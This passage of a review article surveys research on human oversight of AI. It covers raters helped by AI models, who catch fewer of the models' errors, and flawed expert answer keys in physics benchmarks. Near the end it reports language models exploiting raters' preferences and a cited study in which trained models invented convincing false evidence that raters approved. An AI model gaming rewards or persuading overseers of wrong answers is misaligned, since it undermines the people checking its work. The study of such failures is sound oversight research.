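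Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence also did better than people with no help when the AI was right (79% against 71%), and they did no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations were still useful.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, who had now had practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than any assistant had produced, although better raters may also have been more likely to stay. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence cut the odds of a correct verdict on the hard sentences by about 27%.

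*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result with a different kind of help. People saw an AI model's two candidate answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on those it got wrong was not statistically significant.

The largest of these trials also had the least encouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. The team chose tasks that are difficult for AI models. When the raters worked without help, the most common answer among three of them was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. On 12.7% of all questions, the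 raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78%.

The team tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the parts it was confident about. The table shows the share of questions raters answered correctly.

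| Questions | No help | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The overall averages barely change because two effects nearly cancel. With Sonnet's candidates, raters did 7.3 points better on the 65% of questions that Sonnet got right and 16.1 points worse on the rest. Raters are useful to an overseer mainly for catching the AI's errors, and they caught far fewer of them.

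On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time. They did worse than if they had chosen at random from three answers, even though the screen didn't show which one Sonnet preferred. Presumably the wrong answer was more convincing to people as well as to Sonnet.

The effect varied greatly by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias, while Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on a factual test. Sonnet had no web search for that test, so a better-equipped assistant might have lowered accuracy less. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 90% to 81% with Sonnet and 85% with Gemini. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the changes.

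They also tried to decide automatically whether to trust the person or the AI. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and model, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using only the better source. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker succeeded at this because its confidence predicted its errors well, but most of the confidence scores in the later trial did not predict errors well enough.

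### When the expert's answer is wrong

All of these accuracy figures depend on a set of correct answers, usually written or checked by experts. On some subjects, expert answers are no longer a reliable standard. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them.

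The first count of correct answers was lower because the team had marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The team then went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed six well-known physics tests. On the three drawn from textbooks and examinations, they studied 152 questions that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, and found that the model was wrong on only four. In many of the other cases, the grading software had failed to recognise an equivalent formula, so those cases aren't evidence of mistakes by the experts.

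A condensed matter theory test written by specialists is better evidence that specialists make mistakes. Reviewers repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed another. Some had wrong reference answers, and others left out an assumption needed to solve them. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

For most of the tests, the reviewers looked only at questions the model had apparently failed, so they would have missed any where the model and the answer key made the same mistake. The reviewers could also see the model's answer, and a well-written derivation might persuade a physicist much as the invented statistics persuaded Wen and colleagues' readers. For one test, CritPt, the official solutions weren't available, so the reviewers worked out their own, which is a better safeguard.

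Even an expert who is usually right can be a poor standard for grading a more accurate model. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time, a model is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model is right and the expert wrong on 4.9% of problems, the reverse is true on 1.9%, and both are wrong on 0.1%. If their answers differ whenever either is wrong, the model is right in 71% of their disagreements. A grader who trusts the expert would mark the model down in all of them, and training on those grades would teach the model the expert's mistakes.

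Experts remain useful here, but for rechecking disputed answers. When two answers disagreed, Chandra and colleagues checked both, and the physicists recognised their errors once they looked again. This works for problems with a definite answer, but it doesn't settle which of two explanations is more helpful, a question on which even five pathologists hardly agree.

### What carries over from games and robots

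Majority voting also reduces errors in judgements of text, but less than it would if raters' errors were independent. Five independent fact-checkers who are each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues' raters reached 80.6%, with an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence. Some sentences must have been hard for nearly everyone, or misled most people in the same direction.

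Language models also exploit what raters like, as the Pong agent did when it dropped the ball for an easy hit. A person who watches a whole game of Pong can see that the agent is losing, but a rater may read all of a persuasive wrong answer and still believe it.

This affects the usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to keep collecting labels during training. Wen and colleagues used fixed rewards, so raters could not mark down the invented evidence as it appeared. New labels might have helped in the programming task, where students still rejected 52% of the wrong programs, but would probably have made the problem worse in the reading task, where raters approved about two thirds of the wrong answers.

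These studies of text leave other findings untested. Metcalf and colleagues followed a crowd's labels through a whole training run with the Walker robot, but none of these studies does so with a language model, so they don't show whether the crowd falls behind as the model improves. None trains a language model on AI-assisted labels either, so it isn't known whether a few extra points of accuracy on hard sentences would make the model more truthful. Methods that weight raters by skill may also struggle with a fluent wrong answer, because a specialist who objects to it will look unreliable, like the chess player among beginners.
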